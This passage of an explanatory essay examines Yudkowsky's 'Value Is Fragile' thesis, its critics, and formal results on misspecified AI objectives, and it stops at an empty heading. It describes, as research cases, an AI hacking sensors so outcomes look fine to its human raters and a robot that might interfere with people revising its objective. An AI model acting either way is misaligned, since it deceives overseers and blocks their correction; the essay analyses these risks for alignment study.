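# Yudkowsky's "Value Is Fragile" and whether a nearly right specification of value is catastrophic

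## What the 2009 essay claims

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimization for slightly wrong values produces a future that is almost worthless by the right ones. It comes up mostly in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because it concerns how exact a system's goals must be before anyone can safely give it great power. The name comes from *Value is Fragile*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 29 January 2009.

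Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a California nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He shared the blog with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the two had spent much of late 2008 debating there how suddenly machine intelligence might overtake humanity. MIRI later collected that exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The fragility essay came near the end of about two years of almost daily posts, and Yudkowsky introduced its thesis as the statement that relied on more of those posts than any other. He estimated that the full defense made up 75% of what he had written on the blog, said that summarizing it would take more than a day, and mostly just stated the conclusion.

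### The basic vocabulary

Yudkowsky takes his picture of an agent from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. An agent with a utility function U can score an action a by weighting each outcome o by how probable the action makes it:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and a maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The formula doesn't limit what U can reward. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose utility function counts only paperclips. It would turn people and everything else within reach into paperclips because doing so scores highest, not out of ill will.

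Terminal values are what an agent wants for its own sake, and instrumental values are what it wants because they help it get something else. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who wants to inject a sister with penicillin. This wish depends on the belief that penicillin will cure her pneumonia, and it goes away if the belief does. The wish that she live doesn't need a belief like this to support it. In the formula, terminal values make up U, while instrumental values only reflect the probabilities. An agent therefore loses nothing, by its own standards, when it replaces an instrumental value with a better means to the same end.

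### The thesis and its limit

Yudkowsky writes in *Value is Fragile* that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is whatever steers events toward particular outcomes. It could be an AI, which Yudkowsky plainly had in mind, or humanity itself.

The essay does not define "metamorals", but the idea appears in Yudkowsky's earlier post *The Meaning of Right* (2008). There he describes what a person means by "right" as an enormous computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. He includes in it the arguments that would change the person's mind if they heard them, so their present values approximate the ones they would hold after hearing all the arguments. His example is slavery. People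 who had given the lives of slaves no weight came to give them weight, and their descendants regard the change as progress rather than drift. Metamorals are the standards by which people make and judge such changes. A machine that copied the moral opinions of 2009 and froze them would lack those standards.

This argument treats human morality as more or less one thing. Yudkowsky based this on the psychology that humans share, which gave him "much cause to hope" for overlap among neurologically intact humans. One reader of the 2009 essay replied that people differ so much that a future built on some weighted sum of their values would horrify many of them, though it would still be better than a galaxy of paperclips.

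Yudkowsky's claim about fragility, which comes later in the essay, is that losing any one of several components of human value would make the future worthless. He imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one component, such as boredom, concern for whether their experiences are of something real, or regard for conscious experience. He acknowledges that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though he thinks more than one possible blow would. Finding a value whose loss would be regrettable but not catastrophic therefore does not refute him. But he does not estimate how many components are critical or give a test for recognizing them, so the thesis cannot be used to judge how likely a given small mistake is to be catastrophic.

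### Complexity is a different claim

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures human values. Yudkowsky had argued for it in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), against people who believed they had found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe. He pointed out that a parent's love for a child and a child's love for a parent do not derive from each other or from anything deeper. He added that leaving out a single value could lead to a fate worse than death, and cited Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which machines look after people so thoroughly that people no longer run their own lives.

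In *Complexity of value*, a later reference page, Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and reputation. He answers the objection that some of these are only means to others, as freedom is to happiness, by considering how powerful the optimizer is. A program with little power might well increase freedom in order to increase happiness. A very powerful one would look for better means, and a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness would contain more happiness than any society of free people. Anyone who rejects that outcome values freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

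Fragility concerns what happens when a specification of value is nearly right. A specification is whatever tells an AI system what to aim at, whether someone wrote it by hand or the system learned it from data. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, Yudkowsky writes, a machine with 950 of them may produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which lists complexity and fragility as separate theses, compares this to dialing nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted.

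The comparison also shows that value could be complex without being fragile, or fragile without being complex. A photograph takes millions of numbers to describe but still shows the same face after a few hundred of them change, whereas a telephone number is very short and one wrong digit ruins it. Evidence that human values are complicated is therefore not evidence that a near-miss specification, one that captures them almost completely, would be a disaster. It is evidence that mistakes are likely, since a long description has more places to go wrong. The telephone number also overstates Yudkowsky's case, because every digit in it is critical and he said only that some components of value are. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* understates his case. It defines fragility as the thesis that losing a small part of our values "could" lead to results most of us would find "unacceptable",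 and an unacceptable future might still contain a great deal worth having.

### The premises, and the one that is missing

Yudkowsky does not set out the argument of *Value is Fragile* in steps, but it has three main premises. One is that valuable things appear only where a goal system that values them works to create them. He calls this "no free lunch" and argues that a wonderful future will not materialize from nowhere for us, any more than paperclips do for a paperclip maximizer.

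Another premise is that human values do not arise in all possible minds. MIRI calls the general version the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any set of preferences. A paperclip maximizer, for example, evaluates every option, including changing its own goal, by how many paperclips would result. It has no other standard by which to judge the goal pointless and rewrite it, though people often expect a sufficiently clever machine to do so. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky denies that any moral argument could persuade every possible mind.

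The remaining premise is that the loss is permanent. Once human values no longer influence events, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This premise requires the loss to be more or less total. If people keep some power to correct the system, those who want a worthwhile universe can still act. Much of the later dispute over AI systems that learn their values concerns that case.

In the comments, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that his conclusion is improbable because it relies on so many earlier posts, as a conclusion reached through a long chain of uncertain steps would be. He compared himself to someone explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket will not win. The ticket's owner keeps thinking of new reasons to expect to win, and each needs its own rebuttal, but the case against the ticket is simply that the space is big, the target small and the aim poor. On this view,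 most of the 75% consists of rebuttals.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't establish the thesis. They show that a future without the inheritance would not be *optimized* for human values, but things can be valuable without that. The coast of Norway is valuable, for example, though nobody designed it to please anyone. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who reviewed the later debate in 2021, proposed a premise about resources to fill this gap. His premise is that even a decent world by human standards takes matter and energy, and most other goals are best pursued by using that matter and energy differently. An agent with such a goal could use the coast's rock for something else. MIRI had made a similar point about a machine that neither loves nor hates people, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

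The argument depends heavily on this premise. Turner mentions his own proof that, in a standard mathematical model of sequential choice, an agent with no idea which goal is right cannot guarantee keeping more than half of the value it could have achieved. That is a serious loss, but the essay's thesis requires a loss of nearly everything, which ignorance alone does not produce. Near-total loss follows from competition for resources if one system is strong enough to take almost all of them and can always use more to pursue its goals. If several agents divide the resources, or if the system's wants are modest, the inference is much less secure. Turner went on to treat fragility as a question of sensitivity, asking which errors matter under which conditions.

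### The cosmopolitan objection

Yudkowsky opens the essay with an objector who finds its thesis parochial. The objector says that a galaxy full of agents nothing like us might take great interest in their own goals, and that only a bigot would bind the future to the prejudices of one species of ape.

Yudkowsky agrees with part of this objection. He accepts a civilization of beings whose pleasures he could not share and whose life stories he could never understand, and says this is what the future looks like if things go right. He disagrees about what happens if nobody steers the future. The objector expects something strange, but Yudkowsky expects something tedious, a universe "tiled with paperclips". In his view, the objector is imagining alien worlds that a human imagination has already screened for interest.

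He then argues that cosmopolitanism is itself a human value. A paperclip maximizer has no desire for a future that outgrows the past and holds many kinds of mind. Inventors sometimes abandon an old design rule to build a better mousetrap, but they use a higher rule to judge what counts as better. Improving on human morality likewise requires a criterion of improvement, which he says exists only in human brains.

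This seems right as a reply to the cosmopolitan, because anyone who would be sorry to see a future of paperclips has conceded that some futures are better than others. It doesn't work against someone who truly would not mind, though such people are rare. It also doesn't address the many possible minds that inherited nothing from humans but are still very different from paperclip maximizers.

### Hanson's dissent

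Hanson's comment under the essay addressed that middle ground. He wrote that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the grand conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values in the first place, or whether good values were improbable only in the stage after ours. The question is a problem for the "no free lunch" premise because natural selection has no goals and places no value on love or music, yet it produced creatures that value both. If a process without goals produced such values once, it could perhaps do so again.

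Yudkowsky answered that evolution's outcome only seems lucky because people judge it by the values evolution gave them. This explains the apparent luck, but it leaves largely open how often other processes would lead to things that people now would value. If they would do so fairly often, Hanson's doubt remains.

In the same thread, Yudkowsky gave rough odds that an evolved alien species would have traits like ours: high for analogues of pleasure and pain, medium for humanlike boredom, and low for a sense of humor. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he put pleasure and pain at medium and the other two at low. If evolved aliens would probably feel pleasure and pain, the word "any" in the thesis looks too strong. Later readers made this objection with the example of an advanced civilization of octopuses, and noted that the human characters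 in Yudkowsky's own story "Three Worlds Collide" care what happens to alien children. Some replied that a future without humans is worth nothing to humans, however well the octopuses do. A more natural response is to narrow the thesis to minds whose origins have little in common with ours.

Hanson still disagrees with Yudkowsky. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He takes one of their core arguments to be that you can learn little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from the process that formed it, just as nobody could have predicted ice cream or contraception from natural selection. As his title suggests, he worries that this reasoning could count against change in general as well as AI.

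### Written values and inherited values

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky asks for machines to inherit human values but does not say how they should do so. He does not propose that programmers write those values out in full, although his description of minds that contain "almost the whole specification of human value" could suggest it. In *The Meaning of Right*, he had already said that people cannot write down their own moral computation, because it is too large and they do not know what is in it.

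Yudkowsky was more explicit in his 2011 paper "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", which also had a much shorter conference version, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). "Friendly AI" was his name for a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system that turns out well for humanity. He observed that people who first meet the problem tend either to propose a simple design that supposedly solves it or to reply that constraining our creations is unnecessary or wrong. He thought the problem was solvable, though not simply, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further reflection. This is consistent with the reference page, where he defines complexity of value for an AI that must be complete as built, with no further information from people.

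In 2013 MIRI called the alternative "indirect normativity," a term it borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Instead of following a set of good ideas from its programmers, the AI would study human beings, model how they decide, and work out what they would want if they knew everything it knew and understood their own decision processes. MIRI presented this as the way to deal with both complexity and fragility. It expected that if two projects both carried out the approach correctly, the results might be about equally good even if one project's researchers were 20% kinder. But MIRI conceded that nobody could yet describe how to carry it out, even with infinite computing power. One of the main disputes between the two sides now is whether present-day systems that learn from human data have made a real start on it.

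## What is lost without boredom, real contact or consciousness

Yudkowsky imagines minds that lack boredom, concern for what is real or regard for conscious experience. Each example supports his thesis only if whatever is missing from the mind's values is also missing from the future it creates. This doesn't necessarily follow, because agents often produce things they don't value as a means to things they do. The absence must also ruin everything else in that future, rather than only removing the value of the missing thing.

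### One perfect experience, over and over

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind without boredom that finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. In a later interview, Yudkowsky described a version in which an AI takes the stars apart and builds civilizations of minds that all have the most exciting moment ever, again and again. He granted that the moment would be well worth having once. Nobody in this future suffers or wants a change, so the judgment that the repetitions add nothing has to come from people outside it who value variety for its own sake.

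*In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which Yudkowsky wrote earlier that month, explains what he meant by boredom. He ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three most important human qualities, and says that without any one of them we would lose "most of the expected value of the Future". This claim is weaker than the one he made days later, since losing most of the value can still leave a good deal.

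Yudkowsky treats boredom as selective. People don't want to get bored with breathing, so he exempts very low-level processes like it, which have too few variations to avoid repetition and support everything else. He also exempts very general activities, such as thinking or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, because their content varies enormously while the activity stays the same. Novelty matters for activities between these two levels, which count as new if people can still learn something from them. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever fails this test, even if the colors change slightly each time. He suggests that a conscious version of the chess computer Deep Blue might find every game fresh until it could watch its own program and see the same routine run each time.

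The changed colors show that a mind could have boredom and still get it wrong. Aliens who counted two games as different whenever the shading differed would never feel bored, yet by human standards their civilization would do the same thing forever. Aliens with a stricter boredom than ours would drop each game before they got good at it. An AI could have a term for novelty in its utility function and still fill the universe with recolored copies of the same thing. Leaving a value out entirely is a special kind of error, as the AI researcher Katja Grace later objected, but a badly drawn line between "same" and "different" might do about as much damage.

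Hanson doubted that this was the human concept. In a comment on the post, he pointed to people who happily win in the same way year after year, and who want a new car or a promotion for the status rather than for anything it teaches them. One reply was that such lives look uniform only from a distance, since these people still eat different meals and watch different films. That seems right, but it supports only a taste for variety, not the more demanding requirement that each activity bring new insight.

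### Exploring and exploiting

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that boredom can't be peculiar to humans, because any capable agent has to try new things. Computer scientists describe the problem as a tradeoff between exploration (gathering information about the options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far).

Suppose an agent has ten options and doesn't know how rewarding each one is. It tries each one ten times, then sticks with whichever did best. Those 100 trials take up 10% of its turns if it has 1,000 in all, but only 0.01% if it has a million. A longer future gives it a reason to test more carefully, but even a hundred trials of each option would use only 0.1% of the million turns. The agent doesn't tire of the option it chose, which is as rewarding on the last turn as on the first.

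*In Praise of Boredom* applies this to the paperclip maximizer. At first the machine would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips, and it might not make any paperclips until late. As research yielded less, it would shift towards manufacturing, always using the best method it knew. It might hardly try out alternatives at all if working out the answer by thinking used fewer resources. Humans differ because they evolved to feel boredom. It was useful to our ancestors because it made them explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using contraception.

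Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, disagreed. He argued that an agent that keeps doing the same thing gets stuck, so nearly any agent that has to do science or build spaceships will acquire boredom as an instrumental value without anyone programming it in. A gold-mining machine would not get bored with digging holes, but it would get bored with unprofitable research. Human boredom is partly like this too, since people rarely tire of food or sex. Tyler thought the repetition in Yudkowsky's example came from a search that had run out of things to find, and was not typical of efficient agents.

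Yudkowsky answered in the interview that the boredom useful to an ideal decision maker is just the solution to the exploration problem, and that this solution leads to a future people would regard as worthless. The two positions are mathematically compatible. Tyler's kind of boredom lasts as long as searching is worthwhile. With a million turns left, a search that takes up 1,000 of them is worthwhile only if the agent expects it to raise all later payoffs by more than about 0.1%. A long future therefore justifies searching for quite small improvements, but the search stops once the best known option is close enough to the best possible one. How long that takes remains in dispute.

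An agent could take very long to run out of interesting things to learn. A commenter discussing Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* said that learning how to expand through a galaxy would involve experiments on the same scale. Another critic pointed out that mathematics contains problems no algorithm can solve in general, so an agent that needed to solve them would never run out of interesting work. The reply to this used examples from games. Players of middling strength use many different strategies, but the variety shrinks as play approaches perfection. Databases of perfect chess endgames contain winning moves that don't illustrate any idea a human could enjoy. Players have finished Elden Ring, a video game built to occupy experts for hours, in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place.

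Games have fixed rules, so they may exaggerate how quickly the universe would become routine. But if the search ever ends, the proportions still support Yudkowsky's argument. A maximizer that did fascinating research for ten billion years and then made paperclips for a hundred trillion would have spent 0.01% of its time on research.

The argument is weaker if the maximizer has rivals. One reader compared animals that seem to get bored, such as parrots, dogs and humans, with animals that don't, such as spiders and sea urchins. The first group mostly live long lives in changing surroundings and have to keep learning. Competing agents keep changing one another's surroundings, so the results of those 100 test turns would go out of date and the maximizer would have to resume testing. Yudkowsky's example assumes, as his thesis generally does, that one system has won.

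In the comments under *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gave rough odds that rated humanlike boredom as more likely in evolved aliens than in a paperclip maximizer. He rated pleasure and pain as likely in aliens because he thought natural selection would find learning by reward more easily than deliberate planning. He noted that nervous systems commonly get used to repeated stimuli, but that it takes a further step for this to become a value like boredom. He gave no reason for his rating of humor, and all of these odds are guesses.

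### Readers who would take the bliss

Some people accept Yudkowsky's description of the repeated experience but think it would be good. One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to become "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, once people had met other duties such as preventing suffering elsewhere. *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that boredom is useful while it drives progress, but that further progress may eventually not be worth living with less than perfect pleasure. People could then edit boredom out, or choose when to feel it. According to *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom urges readers not to reject perpetual bliss by reflex. The review treats perpetual bliss as the worst that could happen to anyone in his utopia.

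*Against Against Boredom*, a reply, uses a toy model to explain what such an edit would get wrong. An agent tries to maximize the number of future states it can reach, and feels pleasure when that number rises and pain when it falls. If a designer added a positive constant to the feeling, an agent that had stopped making progress would be blissful forever. With a negative constant, it would suffer. Humans seem to have a negative constant, boredom, which drives them out of places where they would otherwise get stuck. Raising the constant makes the agent feel better without improving its situation. In the comments, the *Utopic Nightmares* author replied that people with full control over their own experience would have no better place left to look for, and that growth might eventually bring too little to be worth the pleasure given up for it.

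The model does not settle whether a mind without boredom has lost anything, because the agent's wellbeing in the model is defined by reachable states, while a hedonist defines wellbeing by feelings. If only feelings count, the thousandth replay is worth as much as the first, and the mind has lost nothing. So the example works only for people who want novelty for its own sake. That is probably most people, and Yudkowsky's thesis is about human values, but the case still depends on an ethical view that some thoughtful people reject.

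### Feelings with nothing behind them

The next mind knows almost exactly which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own "experience machine". The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the machine, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

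Nozick's machine is a cleaner test of whether contact with reality matters, because it can supply a rich and varied life that lacks only that contact. Yudkowsky's mind has feelings of discovery without even a simulated discovery, and he calls its future dull and repetitive because its sense of novelty is false. Part of what is wrong with that future is therefore the same lack of variety as in the previous example. When the life is varied, the verdict is less clear. You can refuse the machine for yourself and still think that a long, varied, happy life inside it is worth a good deal. A refusal shows that contact with reality matters, but not that everything else is worthless without it.

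The verdict also depends on what wellbeing is. In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) consider a future full of "happiness machines" that live in bliss without autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, which counts goods such as knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure, that future could lose almost everything of value. On a hedonist theory, the mistake would be to build anything else, because people leading full and striving lives would use up resources that could have supported more bliss. If wellbeing is getting what you want, the machines may be doing perfectly well by their own standards. These theories have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education help people on all of them, but the implications diverge once someone can design minds from scratch.

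An agent needs accurate beliefs about its power supply, but a mind that wants the feeling of friendship can have those beliefs and still have no friends. This weakens the argument some critics have made that any capable agent would need contact with reality, as they have also argued about boredom, because an accurate picture of the world helps with almost any goal.

### Discoveries that nobody enjoys

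The last mind shares every human value except that it doesn't value subjective experience. Yudkowsky pictured an optimizer that isn't conscious and makes genuine discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them. He admitted he did not know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confused him to some extent.

There are two reasons to share his doubt. First, perhaps nothing could make such discoveries without being conscious, in which case the universe would contain conscious observers whether or not the optimizer valued them. Second, even if unconscious discovery is possible, an agent that places no value on experience would eliminate it only if unconscious machinery made discoveries at least as well with no more resources, and if the agent had no other use for conscious beings.

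Years later, readers took this up in an argument over whether a paperclip maximizer's career would be interesting. One critic predicted that its mathematics and engineering would fill better books than any on Earth, and suggested that its internal signals of progress might amount to something like happiness. The critic conceded that a friendly AI could achieve far more value, but thought the maximizer might still produce more than humanity has so far. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure anybody would be there to see it, and that certainly nobody would be there to be happy about it. He thought that equating progress signals with happiness was a factual mistake, and that people would see this if they knew what he knew about minds. As others in the discussion complained, he had not published that knowledge, so it is hard to give his greater confidence much weight.

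The ethical side of the example is stronger. It relies on the view that nothing is good unless someone experiences it, and even hedonists, who see nothing wrong with endless replays or false discoveries, have to agree with Yudkowsky here. A few people disagree. One reader of the essay found beauty in an empty world of overgrown ruins, though partly because people can imagine such a world now. Of Yudkowsky's examples, this one has the widest ethical support, but he was least sure that it could happen.

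### Does value add up or multiply?

Whether losing one component destroys the whole depends on how the components combine. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of resources between two goods, a and b. If the value is √(ab), the best division, five units each, gives a value of 5. An agent whose specification leaves out b puts all ten units into a, and the value falls to 0. If the value is √a + √b instead, the best division gives 4.47 and the same omission gives 3.16, about 71% of the best value. With ten goods, leaving out one would reduce the value by only about 5% if their square roots are added, but would still reduce it to zero if they are multiplied.

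The product falls to exactly zero only if the future contains no b at all:

| Share of resources going to b | Value kept if it is √(ab) | Value kept if it is √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 89% |
| 1% | 20% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 71% |
| 0% | 0% | 71% |

It therefore matters whether pursuing other goals would produce some of the missing good anyway. If b is novelty, the agent that explores for 0.01% of a million turns keeps 2% of the value, even under the product rule.

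Yudkowsky's examples depend on something like multiplicative value, though he does not argue for it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in which the happiness machines appear, proposes it explicitly. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so adding one halves the expected product, which is about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. A single low factor is enough to make the product small. Factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

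They call the model plausible and support it with examples rather than a proof. A future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a future of many different kinds of happy engineered drones. They also describe a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing, they suggest, might be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This is evidence that the parts of a good life depend on each other, but not that losing one of them removes all value, since an average life is worth a lot.

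Another argument in Forethought's essay is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's boredom example. Factors can multiply within each place and time while the totals add up across places and times, as they do for a total utilitarian. If so, the essay argues, some single arrangement of matter yields the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In the second case, the best future is almost exactly what Yudkowsky's mind without boredom creates.

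To condemn that future, you have to think that an experience is worth less if the same one has already happened. Very different rates of decline still lose nearly all the value. If the second replay is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, a million replays are worth about 14 fresh experiences. Even if a replay's worth falls only with the square root of its place in the sequence, the million are worth about 2,000, or 0.2% of a million different experiences of the same quality. The loss stays moderate only if there is a floor. If no replay is ever worth less than a tenth of the first, at least a tenth of the value survives.

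All these percentages compare a future with the best feasible one and don't measure what it contains. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning against picturing low-scoring futures as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Yudkowsky means his three futures to be so worthless that nobody would mourn their loss, and a low score on this scale isn't enough to show that.

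## When a small error ruins the outcome and when it does not

Yudkowsky's three minds each lack a whole component of human value. Grace (2022) objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that such examples show only that "value is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". They are poor evidence about the smaller errors she expects from a system that learns by imitating a lot of data. She could not think of a slight error that would be a disaster. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or weigh satisfaction a little too heavily against joy, but she didn't see why that would ruin the universe it created.

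Grace also argued that human values fill a region, rather than being a single point that an AI has to hit exactly. People would probably still differ after any amount of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future under the AI is on average no worse for you than a future under some other human. You could still lose a lot if you would otherwise have had a say in shaping the future and a stranger's ideal world is worth little to you, but then you have reason to worry about people as well as AI. Grace concluded that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and that nobody knows how close to perfect it has to be.

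### Errors that stay small everywhere

Two alignment researchers, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, replied that it depends on the kind of error. They agreed with Grace about a uniform small error, where the specification's score for every outcome is within some small amount ε of the outcome's true value. A maximizer with such a specification loses at most 2ε. To see why, let U be true value and V the specification's score. Call the best outcome b and the one the maximizer chooses c. Then:

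U(c) ≥ V(c) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first step holds because V overstates the value of c by at most ε. The second holds because the maximizer chose c, so c scores at least as high as b under V. The third holds because V understates the value of b by at most ε. Suppose the best outcome is worth 100 and ε is 1. In the worst case, V scores both that outcome and another worth 98 at 99, and the maximizer picks the one worth 98. The same bound holds for risky actions, because the average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε.

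If every outcome's score is within ε of its true value, a maximizer gets within 2ε of the best outcome available, even if it is powerful enough to have many more outcomes to choose from. A small proportional error is about as harmless. If every score is within 1% of the true value and no value is negative, the maximizer achieves at least 98% of the best possible value. So the claim that value is fragile is not true of every slightly wrong specification.

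### Errors that are large in one place

Jenner and Treutlein were more worried about localized errors. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, none worth more than 100, and a specification scores all of them correctly except one, which is worthless but scores 101. The average error is only about 0.0001, but the maximizer picks the worthless outcome because nothing else scores above 100. The bound still holds, but ε has to cover the largest error, so ε is now 101 and the bound guarantees nothing. Someone who checked 1,000 outcomes at random would have had a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake.

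One example comes from research on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. People judge how things are going from cameras and other sensors, and they train an AI on those judgments. In ordinary situations things look fine when they are fine, so the AI learns a score that is basically right. But the score is just as high when the AI has hacked every sensor to make things look fine. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because people looking at the hacked sensors would approve of what they saw. The AI might even know that people don't want this, but that makes no difference if its goal is the score. A weak system can't hack all the sensors, so the flaw may have no consequences until a system is strong enough to do it.

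This also weakens Grace's argument about the region. Jenner and Treutlein pointed out that the differences between people look more like uniform small errors, since everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them. A specification that approves of the hacking is outside the human region, even if it agrees with people about everything else.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a single wrong score can ruin the outcome in more general settings too. If people rate every state of the world below the top of the scale, some specification that leads to the worst state will pass any test that tolerates even one mistaken score. Their example is a railroad junction with two switches and so four settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one where two trains crash, 0. An AI that agrees about the first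 three but gives the crash a 1 will cause the crash. Each further switch doubles the number of settings, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. In a world that varies continuously, no limit on how often the scores may be wrong is strict enough, because a peak of wrongly high scores can always be narrow enough to stay within the limit.

These results show that disastrous specifications exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural specifications that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The narrow peak in their proof is artificial. The false peak in the hacked-sensor case is more worrying because it would arise from people rewarding what looks good to them.

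### Leaving a component out

If a specification omits a component of value, it is wrong by whatever that component would have contributed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what a maximizer does with such a specification. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Every attribute has a lowest possible level. People give a robot a utility function that includes only some of the attributes.

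If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest level there. Otherwise the robot could still lower one slightly and use the resources to raise a mentioned attribute. This isn't necessarily bad, but their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is, loosely, that going far enough in any direction always leads to states that are impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if total utility is a simple sum across attributes and each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimizing the incomplete specification eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the specification mentions and however the robot optimizes it.

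Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they give the system only two of these to optimize. Whichever two they choose, the total across all four eventually falls below where it started.

The damage from leaving out part of value depends largely on how far that part can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in which value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, neither can go below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness raises it to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0. The result is 64% of the best total, which is still an improvement for people who started with 2 of each. But if beauty could fall to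 −100, the optimizer would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −96.

Neth also objects that the theorem's first condition rules out any utility function with a lower bound, even though incomplete specifications can clearly do harm when utility is bounded below. For Yudkowsky's purposes, the theorem supports a claim about unlimited losses only where utility has no lower bound. Where it has one, the harm from omitting a component of value depends on whether the components are added or multiplied together.

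Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use the model to suggest two remedies. A robot that holds every unmentioned attribute constant can't damage any of them, so a gain by its own specification is a real gain. Such a robot is hard to build, however, because nobody has the full list of attributes to protect. Alternatively, people can revise the specification at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes for which resources currently do the most good. With small enough steps, this guarantees improvement up to a point, provided the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state.

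A specification can include all the attributes that matter and still give them the wrong relative weights. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. With the wrong weights, it could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the worst case, the outcome is as bad as the worst state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

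The loss depends on how far the AI's relative weights are from the true ones. Suppose the true value is 2a + b, the AI maximizes a + 2b, and there are 10 units of resources to divide between a and b. People would put all ten into a, for a value of 20, but the AI puts all ten into b, for a true value of only 10. If the true value is instead 1.01a + b and the AI maximizes a + 1.01b, the AI still puts everything into b instead of a, but the loss is only about 1%, so a future can be completely different from the one people would have chosen and still be almost as good.

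### What "small" means

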